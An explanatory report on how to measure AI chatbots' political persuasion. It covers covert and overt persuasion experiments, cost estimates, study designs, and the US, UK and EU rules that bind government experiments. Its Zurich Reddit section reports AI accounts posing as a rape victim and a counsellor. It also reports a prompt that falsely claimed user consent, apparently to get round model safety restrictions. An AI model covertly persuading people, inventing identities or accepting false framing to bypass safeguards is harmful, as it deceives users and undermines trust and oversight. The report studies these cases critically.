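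### Limits in both directions

Some features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would be for a real company. Few Americans hold firm views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gave people little reason to resist. Participants also kept chatting because they were paid. Finally, basic income offered unusually many openings for persuasion, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

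Other features of the study limited the chatbot's influence. The researchers told it to be brief and to stay silent when the subject didn't fit, but a company willing to risk detection could make it push harder. The researchers changed only its instructions, but a company could retrain the model. Participants had used the service for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information.

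The chatbot also argued weakly against basic income, often conceding the policy's benefits first. Most of the covert group received these arguments, which moved supporters by 0.022 SD, while the arguments in favour moved opponents by 0.057 SD. In the overt conversation, effects were larger on supporters, so weak delivery seems a likelier explanation for the gap than supporters being harder to persuade.

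The changes midway through don't bias the comparison, because every group received the same news story and suggested questions. But they do affect how to interpret the 0.034 SD, which is the effect of a covert chatbot on a service that was steering people towards its subject. The changes also packed much of the exposure into the last three weeks, so the arguments would have been fresher in people's minds at the final survey.

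The researchers planned a second follow-up four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. This weakens the tenfold comparison between the peak effect of an overt conversation and the effect of arguments spread over weeks. The overt effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded months later. If the overt effect also faded here while a covert chatbot kept repeating its arguments, the gap would narrow.

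### The same gap before chatbots

Political scientists encountered this problem when studying leaflets and doorstep campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. Contact in the last two months before a general election changed candidate choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier contact sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared when they surveyed voters again.

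The average effect was larger for ballot measures, at 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman argue that in a general election most people vote by party label, and by the final weeks they have already heard the arguments they care about. Ballot measures carry no party label, so a new argument can persuade more people.

That makes ballot measures the fairer comparison for basic income. On the imaginary $1,500 ballot, the covert chatbot's 1-point effect is about 2 points among the people it reached. The margin of error includes both zero and 3.2 points, so on this evidence a covert chatbot may do about as well as an ordinary campaign leaflet.

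Low exposure can't explain every small effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either real campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Nearly everyone in the treatment groups saw the message and answered questions immediately afterwards, but the advertisements moved candidates' favourability by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the 0.7-point effect on voting intention was indistinguishable from zero. The results were similar for attack and promotional advertisements, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

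The covert chatbot also moved people 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and Velez and colleagues compare the two results. The match is partly a coincidence, because the advertisements had little effect even though every participant had just watched one, while the chatbot's average includes many people the chatbot never reached.

A public body can't estimate an effect in ordinary life by reducing a survey result by a standard percentage, because how much the effect shrinks depends on the subject, how close an election is, how many people the message reaches and how long ago they heard it.

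### Counting the cost of an audience

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance, and the framework adds the cost of getting people to receive the message. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of one exposure divided by that exposure's effect.

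To find that price, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. In their survey experiment, support for the chatbot's position was still about 5 points higher roughly a month later. If the effect is as large among people recruited through the ads, the cost is 3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people $1 to chat lowered that figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that a campaign video costs $100 per persuaded voter.

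The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over the video depends on the researchers' assumption that all of the chatbot's effect survives outside the survey but only 1% of the video's does. The 1% was the lowest answer they got when they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the highest was 60%. If 14% survives in both cases, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530.

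That reversal is also uncertain, because the experts were guessing about videos, and someone who clicks on an invitation may pay more attention than a viewer waiting for an advertisement to end. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say the people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the Prolific workers. For a rough comparison, the covert effect in the basic-income experiment was about 9% of the overt one.

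The figures on scale are more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Better models would increase the number of votes but not the number of conversations. Chen and colleagues later found that newer models persuade better than campaign videos in surveys, but people still have to talk to them. Simon also regards getting people's attention as harder than persuading them.

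The framework fits a campaign that has to pay to reach people. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience and can change the chatbot's hidden instructions at almost no cost, but it risks users or outside auditors noticing. The framework also leaves out AI-written social media posts, which people see without agreeing to a conversation.

### Why surveys might understate the risk

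The evidence so far suggests that survey experiments overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. But these experiments also leave out things that could make a chatbot more persuasive. People talk to their usual assistant for months, it may remember what they told it, and they may come to trust it more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested part of this by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier sessions, some had a summary of the participant's answers to a personal questionnaire, and some had neither. People's sense of the chatbot's closeness, competence and usefulness changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation. But everyone had the same five sessions, so the researchers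 had no comparison group with fewer sessions and inferred the effect of repetition from changes over time. They measured closeness and reliance on advice, which may or may not make someone easier to persuade about politics.

The basic-income experiment offers only weak evidence that trust matters. People who trusted the service beforehand moved by 0.060 SD and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment also found no build-up over eight weeks, but with about one persuasive conversation per person, there was little to accumulate. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, is a better source for studying heavier repetition. In it, people discussed one fixed topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model across four weeks. The dataset can show whether the effects of repeated arguments add up or wear off, but not how often people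 would choose to hear them, because the researchers set the topic.

The lack of training in persuasion is the more worrying omission. The covert chatbot ran on standard commercial models with an added instruction. Training models specifically to persuade, as in the levers study, could strengthen each covert mention and perhaps make it harder to spot. Velez and colleagues list the lack of such training among the reasons their result might understate what a determined company could do. They also warn that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

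Covert persuasion was still weak in the one long experiment that tested it. But given these caveats, a public body shouldn't treat 0.034 SD as a ceiling, especially for a company that controls both the model and the audience.

### Designs that narrow the gap

The easiest improvement is to measure exposure separately, which developers can do without trying to persuade anyone, by counting how often a subject comes up in ordinary use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. A public body could multiply such rates by the effects found in a survey experiment. The result would probably overstate the effect in ordinary life, because people who raise politics unprompted tend to be the most engaged and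 the hardest to persuade.

A survey experiment can also let some participants choose. Suppose the transport ministry assigns 500 people to the speed-limit chat and 500 to the gardening chat, and lets another 500 pick either. If 20% of the last group pick speed limits and the group scores 1 point higher than the gardening group, the effect on those who chose speed limits is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points. The 20% is the more useful result, because with 500 people it is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The 5-point effect would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, and the ministry would need thousands more people to estimate it precisely. Choosing between two paid chats is also very different from deciding to open one at home.

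Random encouragement gets closer to that decision. The ministry could email a link to the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its sample, survey everyone later, and divide the difference in average opinion between the halves by the difference in the share who used the chatbot. If a quarter of the invited people and nobody else used it, an effect of 0.24 SD per conversation would become 0.06 SD across the invited group. The ministry would then need about 4,400 people per group, compared with 270 when it can guarantee the conversation. At the 0.9% response rate of the Meta advertisement, it would need more than 3 million per group. The email itself must not change opinions, or the estimate for the chatbot will include the email's effect. An offer to try a new transport assistant would be safer than one that mentions speed limits.

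A custom platform like the one for basic income raises exposure by getting people to use the chatbot every week, and it records exactly what they see. But it is expensive and attracts an unrepresentative sample. Only about one in 1,600 invited voters entered the experiment, and 83% of those had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. A public body that built such a platform would also hold months of citizens' private conversations.

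For social media, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that changes what they see on sites they already use. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Their extension reordered, removed or added posts to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. Among 9,386 people, it lowered hostility by 0.03 SD, about as much as the covert chatbot changed views on basic income. The extension worked only on desktop computers and left phone feeds unchanged, which probably diluted the effect. More than 17,000 people installed it, but the last survey drew only 3,739 responses, though those who left didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

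An extension could show AI-written posts in the same way. It changes only the volunteer's own screen, so other readers of a thread aren't affected, as they were when researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit. Everyone's feed is different, though, so volunteers don't all see the same material. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that solves this by placing posts and comments chosen by the researchers inside Reddit's normal interface, and reports a 219-person test of how convincing the result looked.

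Platforms can reach far more people, including those on phones. In experiments with Meta, academics changed how Facebook and Instagram ordered posts, switched off resharing, and showed people less from sources they agreed with. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes. Such partnerships depend on the company, and Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, call them "rare, ad hoc, and highly selective". They propose using open networks such as Bluesky instead. Anyone can build a feed, an app or a moderation service for Bluesky, so researchers can change what volunteers see there without asking the company. The drawback is that Bluesky has fewer and less typical users than the dominant platforms.

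Campaigns make even more realistic partners. For their nine new studies, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Working America paid for the experiments, wrote the scripts and decided which voters to approach, so the results show what a real campaign achieves. A government would find this arrangement hard to copy because its partner would be trying to win.

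## Which rules bind a public body

When a government designs its own experiment, the laws and review bodies it answers to depend on who pays for the study, where the participants live and what they know beforehand. This is because legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for other purposes, such as medical research, public spending and the sale of AI products.

Suppose a government wants to know how far a chatbot can shift opinion on a higher fuel tax. It recruits 2,000 adults. Half of them chat for ten minutes with a model that argues for or against the increase, and the rest have a placebo conversation. The government could run this study in three ways:

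- **Open:** the consent form explains that the chatbot may try to change people's minds.
- **Cover story:** people agree to take part but believe they are rating the chatbot's writing style.
- **Covert:** the government puts the chatbot in a messaging app and never tells users that they are in an experiment.

### Whether the American research rule applies

The main American regulation is the Common Rule (part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations), which covers federally conducted or funded research on people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) dates the rule to 1991 and treats the 2017 revision as the version in force.

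The Common Rule applies only to agencies that have adopted it. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) lists the 16 departments and agencies that issued the revision. Commerce, Defense and Transportation are on the list, but the Treasury, the obvious department to study a tax, is not. If Treasury staff ran the fuel-tax study alone and with Treasury money, the rule might not cover it, though it would cover the same study at the Department of Commerce.

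The study must also count as research. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The fuel-tax study fits because its purpose is to learn how well AI persuades people in general. A department that only wanted to check whether its own tax-help chatbot gave clear answers could reasonably argue that it wasn't doing research.

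The rule excludes some activities that look like research, including "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national-security missions. Each agency decides for itself which activities qualify. An agency might argue that measuring how easily chatbots sway Americans supports a security mission. That argument would be weak for the fuel-tax study, because this exclusion covers operations, and randomly assigning 2,000 people to learn something general meets the rule's definition of research. But the rule doesn't require the agency to publish its decision or have anyone outside the agency confirm it.

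A department head can also waive the rule for a study that does count as research. The department normally has to notify the federal research-protection office in advance, publish the waiver and justify it under the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. An agency that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have a reason to call its study an operation rather than research.

### Two exemptions

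The Common Rule exempts several kinds of research from most of its requirements. Ordinary opinion surveys usually qualify under an exemption for studies limited to surveys, interviews, tests or observing public behaviour. The fuel-tax study doesn't fit that exemption because its chatbot tries to change people's answers, so it would have to use the one for "benign behavioral interventions".

This exemption is for adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of their answers. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a "significant adverse lasting impact". The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention*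 (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, says the exemption is meant for research where ethics review would add little protection.

The open version of the fuel-tax study would probably qualify. The condition on lasting impact is the hardest to apply, because more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinion in the levers study remained after a month, and that effect isn't obviously adverse. Someone who changed their mind because of sound evidence hasn't been harmed, while someone who still believes an invented statistic a month later arguably has. The rule doesn't cover this difference, so an agency that wants to rely on this exemption should check the chatbot's accuracy first.

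The cover-story version qualifies for the exemption only if participants are told beforehand that they won't know the research's nature or purpose, or may be misled about it, and agree to take part. The study loses the exemption if its consent form presents it as a test of writing style without that warning. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has the same condition in its own regulations. The covert version can't qualify because its participants haven't agreed to take part.

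Researchers who plan a follow-up a month later may need to keep a link between participants and their answers. If the researchers can readily identify participants and a leak could damage someone's reputation or job, an ethics committee must do a limited review of the privacy protections.

Another exemption covers federal projects that study or improve public benefit and service programmes. An agency could use it to test whether a chatbot helps more eligible families claim food aid. The exemption has none of the conditions about harm, advance agreement or deception, but the agency must put the project on a public list before starting.

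The fuel-tax study doesn't fit the exemption for improving services, because it examines opinions about a tax and not how a service works. But the exemption's limits could be hard to enforce. Suppose an agency put the chatbot on a benefits website and called the study a test of better ways to explain the programme. If the chatbot also defended the government's spending plans, the agency would be using the exemption to run a political persuasion experiment.

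| | Benign-intervention exemption | Federal-programme exemption | Consent waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must people agree in advance? | Yes | No such condition | No |
| Can researchers hide the purpose? | Only if people accept this in advance | No condition | Yes, if the committee's other conditions hold |
| Limit on harm | Harmless, with no significant adverse lasting impact likely | None specified | Minimal risk |
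| Ethics committee's role | None, or a limited privacy review | None | Must document that every condition holds |
| Public notice beforehand | No | Yes | No |

### Committee review and consent waivers

If no exemption applies, an ethics committee has to approve the study. The committee must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in the review. Officials can block a study the committee has approved but can't overrule a rejection, which is a valuable safeguard when a minister wants results quickly.

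The committee can waive consent, or let researchers leave out some of the information that a consent form normally contains, if it finds that:

1. the study involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or change;
3. any identifiable information they use is necessary in that form;
4. the waiver or change won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
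5. participants will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

For the cover-story version, a committee could let the researchers withhold the true purpose until the end of the study. It would have no good reason to waive consent altogether, since people on a paid panel are easy to ask for consent.

The covert version is harder to decide. The researchers could argue that asking for consent would change how people respond and so make the study impracticable, a word the rule doesn't define. They could also argue that the risk is minimal, because the rule compares it with the risks of daily life and people hear political arguments every day. But those arguments rarely come from a system that out-persuades champion debaters, or from a government hiding its role. A committee could reasonably find that secretly trying to change citizens' political opinions adversely affects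 their rights, even if it causes no measurable harm.

### Defence money, intelligence agencies and propaganda

Other American rules can prohibit a study that a committee would allow. Section 980 of title 10 of the US Code bars the Department of Defense from funding research that uses a person as an experimental subject without informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense can make exceptions for some medical research, but these wouldn't cover a persuasion study. A committee's waiver is therefore not enough to run the covert version on defence money. It is less clear whether the section bars the cover-story version, because it doesn't specify how much participants have to know.

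Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence activities, forbids intelligence agencies to conduct, sponsor or contract for research on people except under HHS guidelines. An agency therefore can't avoid those guidelines by declining to adopt the Common Rule. The order also bars covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media, so calling a study an operation wouldn't free an agency to do this.

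Congress's yearly spending laws prohibit all agencies from using appropriated money for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" within the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, interprets this to include covert propaganda, meaning material that an agency produces while hiding its role from the audience. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban with a social media message that supporters shared from their own accounts and that did not identify the agency as its author.

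A chatbot that secretly argued for the government's own fuel tax would risk the same finding. Having it argue for or against the tax at random would make it look less like propaganda, but the agency would still be hiding its role. The simplest protection is a consent form that names the agency, which is possible in the open and cover-story versions of the experiment but not in the covert one.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a more mundane obstacle to the cover-story version. A federal agency that wants to ask ten or more members of the public the same questions generally has to publish notices inviting comment and then get clearance from the White House budget office. The agency would have to describe the study publicly while planning to hide its purpose from participants, and although few panel members read such notices, a journalist might.

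### Guidance and internal review in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the Common Rule for social research. Civil servants follow ethics guidance from Government Social Research, the civil service's profession for social researchers. The guidance calls for a clear public benefit, sound methods, informed consent and as little personal and social harm as possible. Because it mentions social harm, reviewers have a reason to consider people outside the study. But it is professional guidance, so a department doesn't break the law just by ignoring it.

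AISI's research assurance board and committees at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved the levers study. The study probably went to the university committees because Hackenburg and colleagues included researchers from both institutions.

Whether a study gets outside review therefore depends partly on who the researchers are. If AISI staff ran the fuel-tax study without academic partners, the internal board might be the only body to review it. AISI could solve this by sending every influence experiment to an outside committee.

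### The European Union's AI Act and data-protection law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and their uses, so it can apply to an experiment because of what the chatbot does. The Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour if the techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that gives honest arguments about fuel tax is well outside this ban. A chatbot told to lie comes closer, although it is hard to show that a changed opinion about a tax is a significant harm.

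The Act also lists as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Measuring opinions on fuel tax wouldn't normally meet that description. But if the tax were about to go to a referendum, the same chatbot could become high-risk, because the classification depends on its intended use.

Anyone who tests a high-risk system of this kind in real-world conditions needs an approved testing plan and participants' informed consent. The only exception to consent is for some law-enforcement testing, so a European ministry couldn't ask a committee to waive it as an American agency could. Participants have to know the nature and objectives of the test before they agree, which makes it very difficult to use a cover story.

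Some experiments fall outside these provisions. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A chatbot built only for the fuel-tax study might qualify for the research exclusion, but it's less clear whether a commercial assistant with an added persuasive instruction would. The testing rules also apply only outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A chatbot in a messaging app clearly meets that condition, but a conversation inside an online questionnaire arguably doesn't.

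The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems has applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include influencing votes, to 2 December 2027. The rules on real-world testing are in a different chapter, so a ministry shouldn't assume that the postponement gives it another year of testing without consent.

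Data-protection law applies whatever the chatbot's risk category. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions, like health and religion, as a special category of data that organisations may not process without a specific legal ground. Explicit consent is one such ground, but the regulation's preamble says consent may not be freely given when there is a clear imbalance of power, for example when a public authority asks for it. The ground for scientific research may be safer, though it needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the data. A ministry should therefore ask people whether they want to take part and separately establish its legal ground for keeping their answers. British law treats political opinions in much the same way.

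### What committees leave out

Openly persuasive studies easily fit the benign-intervention exemption, so American committees often class them as exempt. No committee then has to weigh a study's risks against its benefits.

Full review would still leave a gap, because the Common Rule's approval criteria concern "risks to subjects". Under the rule, committees also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This exclusion covers later uses of the results, such as a party using the fuel-tax transcripts to build a better campaign chatbot, but not the experiment's direct effects, such as participants voting differently. However, a changed election result isn't a risk to any particular subject, so a committee has no clear criterion for considering it.

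This hardly matters with 2,000 participants. If an agency ran the covert version on 2 million voters before a referendum, the risk to each person would be no greater, but a chatbot that shifted 1% of their votes would change 20,000 votes. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of roughly 1% for eight weeks of covert persuasion on basic income.

The instruction that committees ignore later uses of the results makes sense for a university, where a committee shouldn't be able to veto research because it dislikes the policies that might follow. It makes less sense when the body running the experiment could use the results on its own citizens, because the committee must not count that use as a risk.

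Professional norms fill part of this gap. In April 2020 the council of the American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*. Under these principles, researchers "cannot outsource ethical reflection" to review boards or regulators, since complying with the law and getting a committee's approval are not always enough. Researchers also have to consider how their work affects political processes, in addition to participants. A team that learned its fuel-tax study was exempt would still have to decide for itself whether running the study was ethical.

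APSA describes the principles as a prompt for reflection and open discussion. They are not rules or a checklist, and APSA doesn't intend them as a way to obstruct research or punish researchers. Researchers with a good reason can depart from them but should acknowledge and justify the departure in publications and presentations.

This reliance on publication is a weakness when the state runs the experiment. The principles are for political scientists and journal editors, so they don't cover most civil servants. Academics who do commissioned work should try to follow the guidance on political impact if they plan to publish the work or present it to other scholars, but an internal government study may never be published or presented to scholars. A public body that takes the principles seriously should therefore publish its ethical reasoning even when it keeps some of the results private.

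### The case against heavier review

Many researchers who run field experiments worry more about too much review than too little. In *EGAP Committee Memo on the Report of the APSA Ad-Hoc Committee*, Nickerson, Platas and colleagues collected objections to a draft of the APSA principles from members of Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), a network that focuses on such experiments. Members feared that journal editors or ethics committees unfamiliar with political science would use vague principles to block studies. One pointed out that field experimenters could not know in advance what other political scientists might find objectionable.

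They also thought the draft dwelt on risks and neglected benefits. One provision would have required consent from everyone directly affected by an attempt to influence a political process. Taken literally, this could have ruled out almost any study with a political effect, because nobody can get consent from a whole electorate. Nickerson and colleagues also mention committees that rejected surveys merely for asking about abortion or sexual assault, in case the words caused trauma. These are anecdotes, but they show how a committee can be strict without protecting anyone.

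APSA's final version addresses some of these complaints. It states that it should not be used as a tool for obstruction, and it limits the consent provision to people whom the research directly engages.

The Common Rule covers research but not ordinary government communication, which is a further argument against heavier review. An agency could release its fuel-tax chatbot to millions of people as an information service without needing an ethics committee's approval. If the agency randomly withheld the chatbot from half of them to measure its effect, it would probably be doing research and might need approval. If review is slow enough, officials may skip the experiment and release the chatbot anyway, exposing the public to the same influence without measuring it.

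The American government is moving towards lighter review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the Common Rule among regulations the department is considering revising to reduce burdens, partly by "expanding exemptions for certain low-risk research activities". LeadingAge's *2026 Regulatory Plan and Unified Agenda Released* (2026) dates the government-wide plan to 3 July. HHS doesn't specify which activities it would exempt. Exempting more small, open survey experiments would do little harm, since committees add little protection there. But an exemption that defined low risk only by the possible harm to each participant might also cover very large political experiments.

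Nickerson and colleagues suggest a worksheet on which researchers record the costs, benefits and risks for each group their study affects, including people who aren't participants. They propose making it as routine as a written analysis plan. For an open study with 2,000 panel members, a published worksheet and a quick outside check would probably be enough. A covert experiment on millions of voters needs a reviewer with the power to refuse it because of its political effects. The Common Rule doesn't clearly give ethics committees that power, and more paperwork for every study wouldn't provide it.

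## Consent when knowing about the study may change the result

Before people can consent to an experiment, researchers have to tell them something about it, and that information may change how they react. People might learn that they are in a study, that they are talking to an AI system, or that the system is trying to persuade them. The target of a real covert campaign gets no such warning, so the transport ministry may decide that it can only get realistic results if it doesn't ask for consent.

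Some kinds of knowledge seem to affect the results more than others. Velez and colleagues cite 2026 research in which chatbots were less persuasive when people thought them politically biased or had received a brief lesson in AI literacy. They also cite work in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was human. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may therefore distort the results less than telling them what it is meant to persuade them of.

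In the best-known precedent, Facebook hid some emotionally positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although few people who click "agree" expect researchers to try to alter their mood. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the experiment, and Facebook later admitted it had handled it the wrong way.

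### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with Reddit users who did not know they were in an experiment. The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

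In their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers explain that they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- Generic replies used only the post's title and text.
- Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.
- "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

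For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account that looked human then posted the winner.

The prompt for the model that inferred personal details contained the claim that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none had consented. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, which also instructed the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* argues that the researchers included the false claim to get round the models' safety restrictions. Whoever wrote the prompt evidently understood that consent would make the request more acceptable.

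Many of the accounts used invented identities. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators describe AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity. An AI model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in a sample of 100. All of these identity claims were false because an AI wrote the comments. The Zurich team says it read each comment before posting to make sure it was harmless, which means that people approved the false claims.

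Sources differ on the experiment's size. The draft paper counts 1,061 posts that received a reply, while The Decoder reports 1,783 comments. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers said they had started with 34 accounts, 21 of which were soon "shadow-banned", meaning that other users couldn't see their posts. The draft paper leaves this out. It reports that users never suspected AI and presents this as a sign of how easily AI-run accounts could blend into online communities, but most of the experiment's accounts lasted less than two weeks.

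### Review, warning and aftermath

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding. The researchers later acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rules, yet their draft paper describes the study as approved.

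The experiment also changed after the review. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The university disclaimed responsibility for the experiment, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before it began, and that none of the university's researchers or students were working on it at the time.

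The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint and told the forum on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the principal investigator, but it had also called the risks minimal and argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. They first defended the study and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

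Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. By late May 2025 it was also doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo. The university does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry, nor Reddit the outcome of its legal demands.

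Researchers still use the AI's comments because Reddit let the moderators release them. Jaidka and Ahmed defend studying them, arguing that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk. They analyze only the AI's side of the exchanges, so their analysis doesn't expose the people who replied.

### The defence and the critics

The researchers argued that no study based on consent could answer their question. Ho reports that they told the forum that paid participants in artificial settings don't behave like people who don't know someone is trying to persuade them, and that real bad actors give no warning. They also pointed out that the forum's members ask to have their views challenged, and that 10 to 15 AI comments were negligible among about 7,000 a day.

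The researchers were right that paid surveys can mislead, as the eight-week basic-income experiment later confirmed. But the members of r/ChangeMyView had asked for arguments from people. A survivor's testimony persuades readers because they believe the events happened, and people who invite disagreement have not agreed to be given invented testimony.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, is more concerned about the forum, which may stop working if members can't trust that they are talking to people. This concern also weakens the argument that a few comments a day were negligible, because discovering even a small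 number of bots gives members a reason to doubt any stranger.

The moderators contrasted the experiment with research by OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. According to Pursuit, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the posts. That avoids the ethical problem, but the testers know that they are judging arguments, and the opinions being challenged aren't their own, so their evaluations don't measure whether the posts would change the minds of people who hold those opinions.

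### Why the results would not have settled the question

According to the draft paper, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the design couldn't have supported that conclusion even if everyone had consented.

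The researchers randomised posts between three kinds of AI reply, but they didn't randomise whether a human or an AI replied. The human figure covers everyone who chose to reply directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a sentence or two, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The AI also skipped posts that required recent knowledge. The researchers report in their draft that the results held after adjusting for how quickly comments appeared, but that adjustment deals with only one difference between the human and AI comments.

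A delta is also a poor measure of opinion. In an example from the draft, someone who wants higher pay for certain teachers awards one to thank a commenter for raising factors they had ignored. That person may still hold much the same view the next day, and someone else may change their mind without awarding a delta. The researchers didn't measure opinions on a scale before and after the exchange or follow up to see whether any change lasted.

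They also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had later deleted them. If people were more likely to delete a post after an irritating reply, the surviving posts make the AI look better than it was. If the three groups were of equal size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's average success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. This is an extreme assumption, and 7% is still above the human figure, but it shows how much the missing posts could change the result.

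Even a reliable delta rate would have combined the effects of good arguments and false testimony. A person willing to pose as a trauma counsellor might have earned more deltas too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying.

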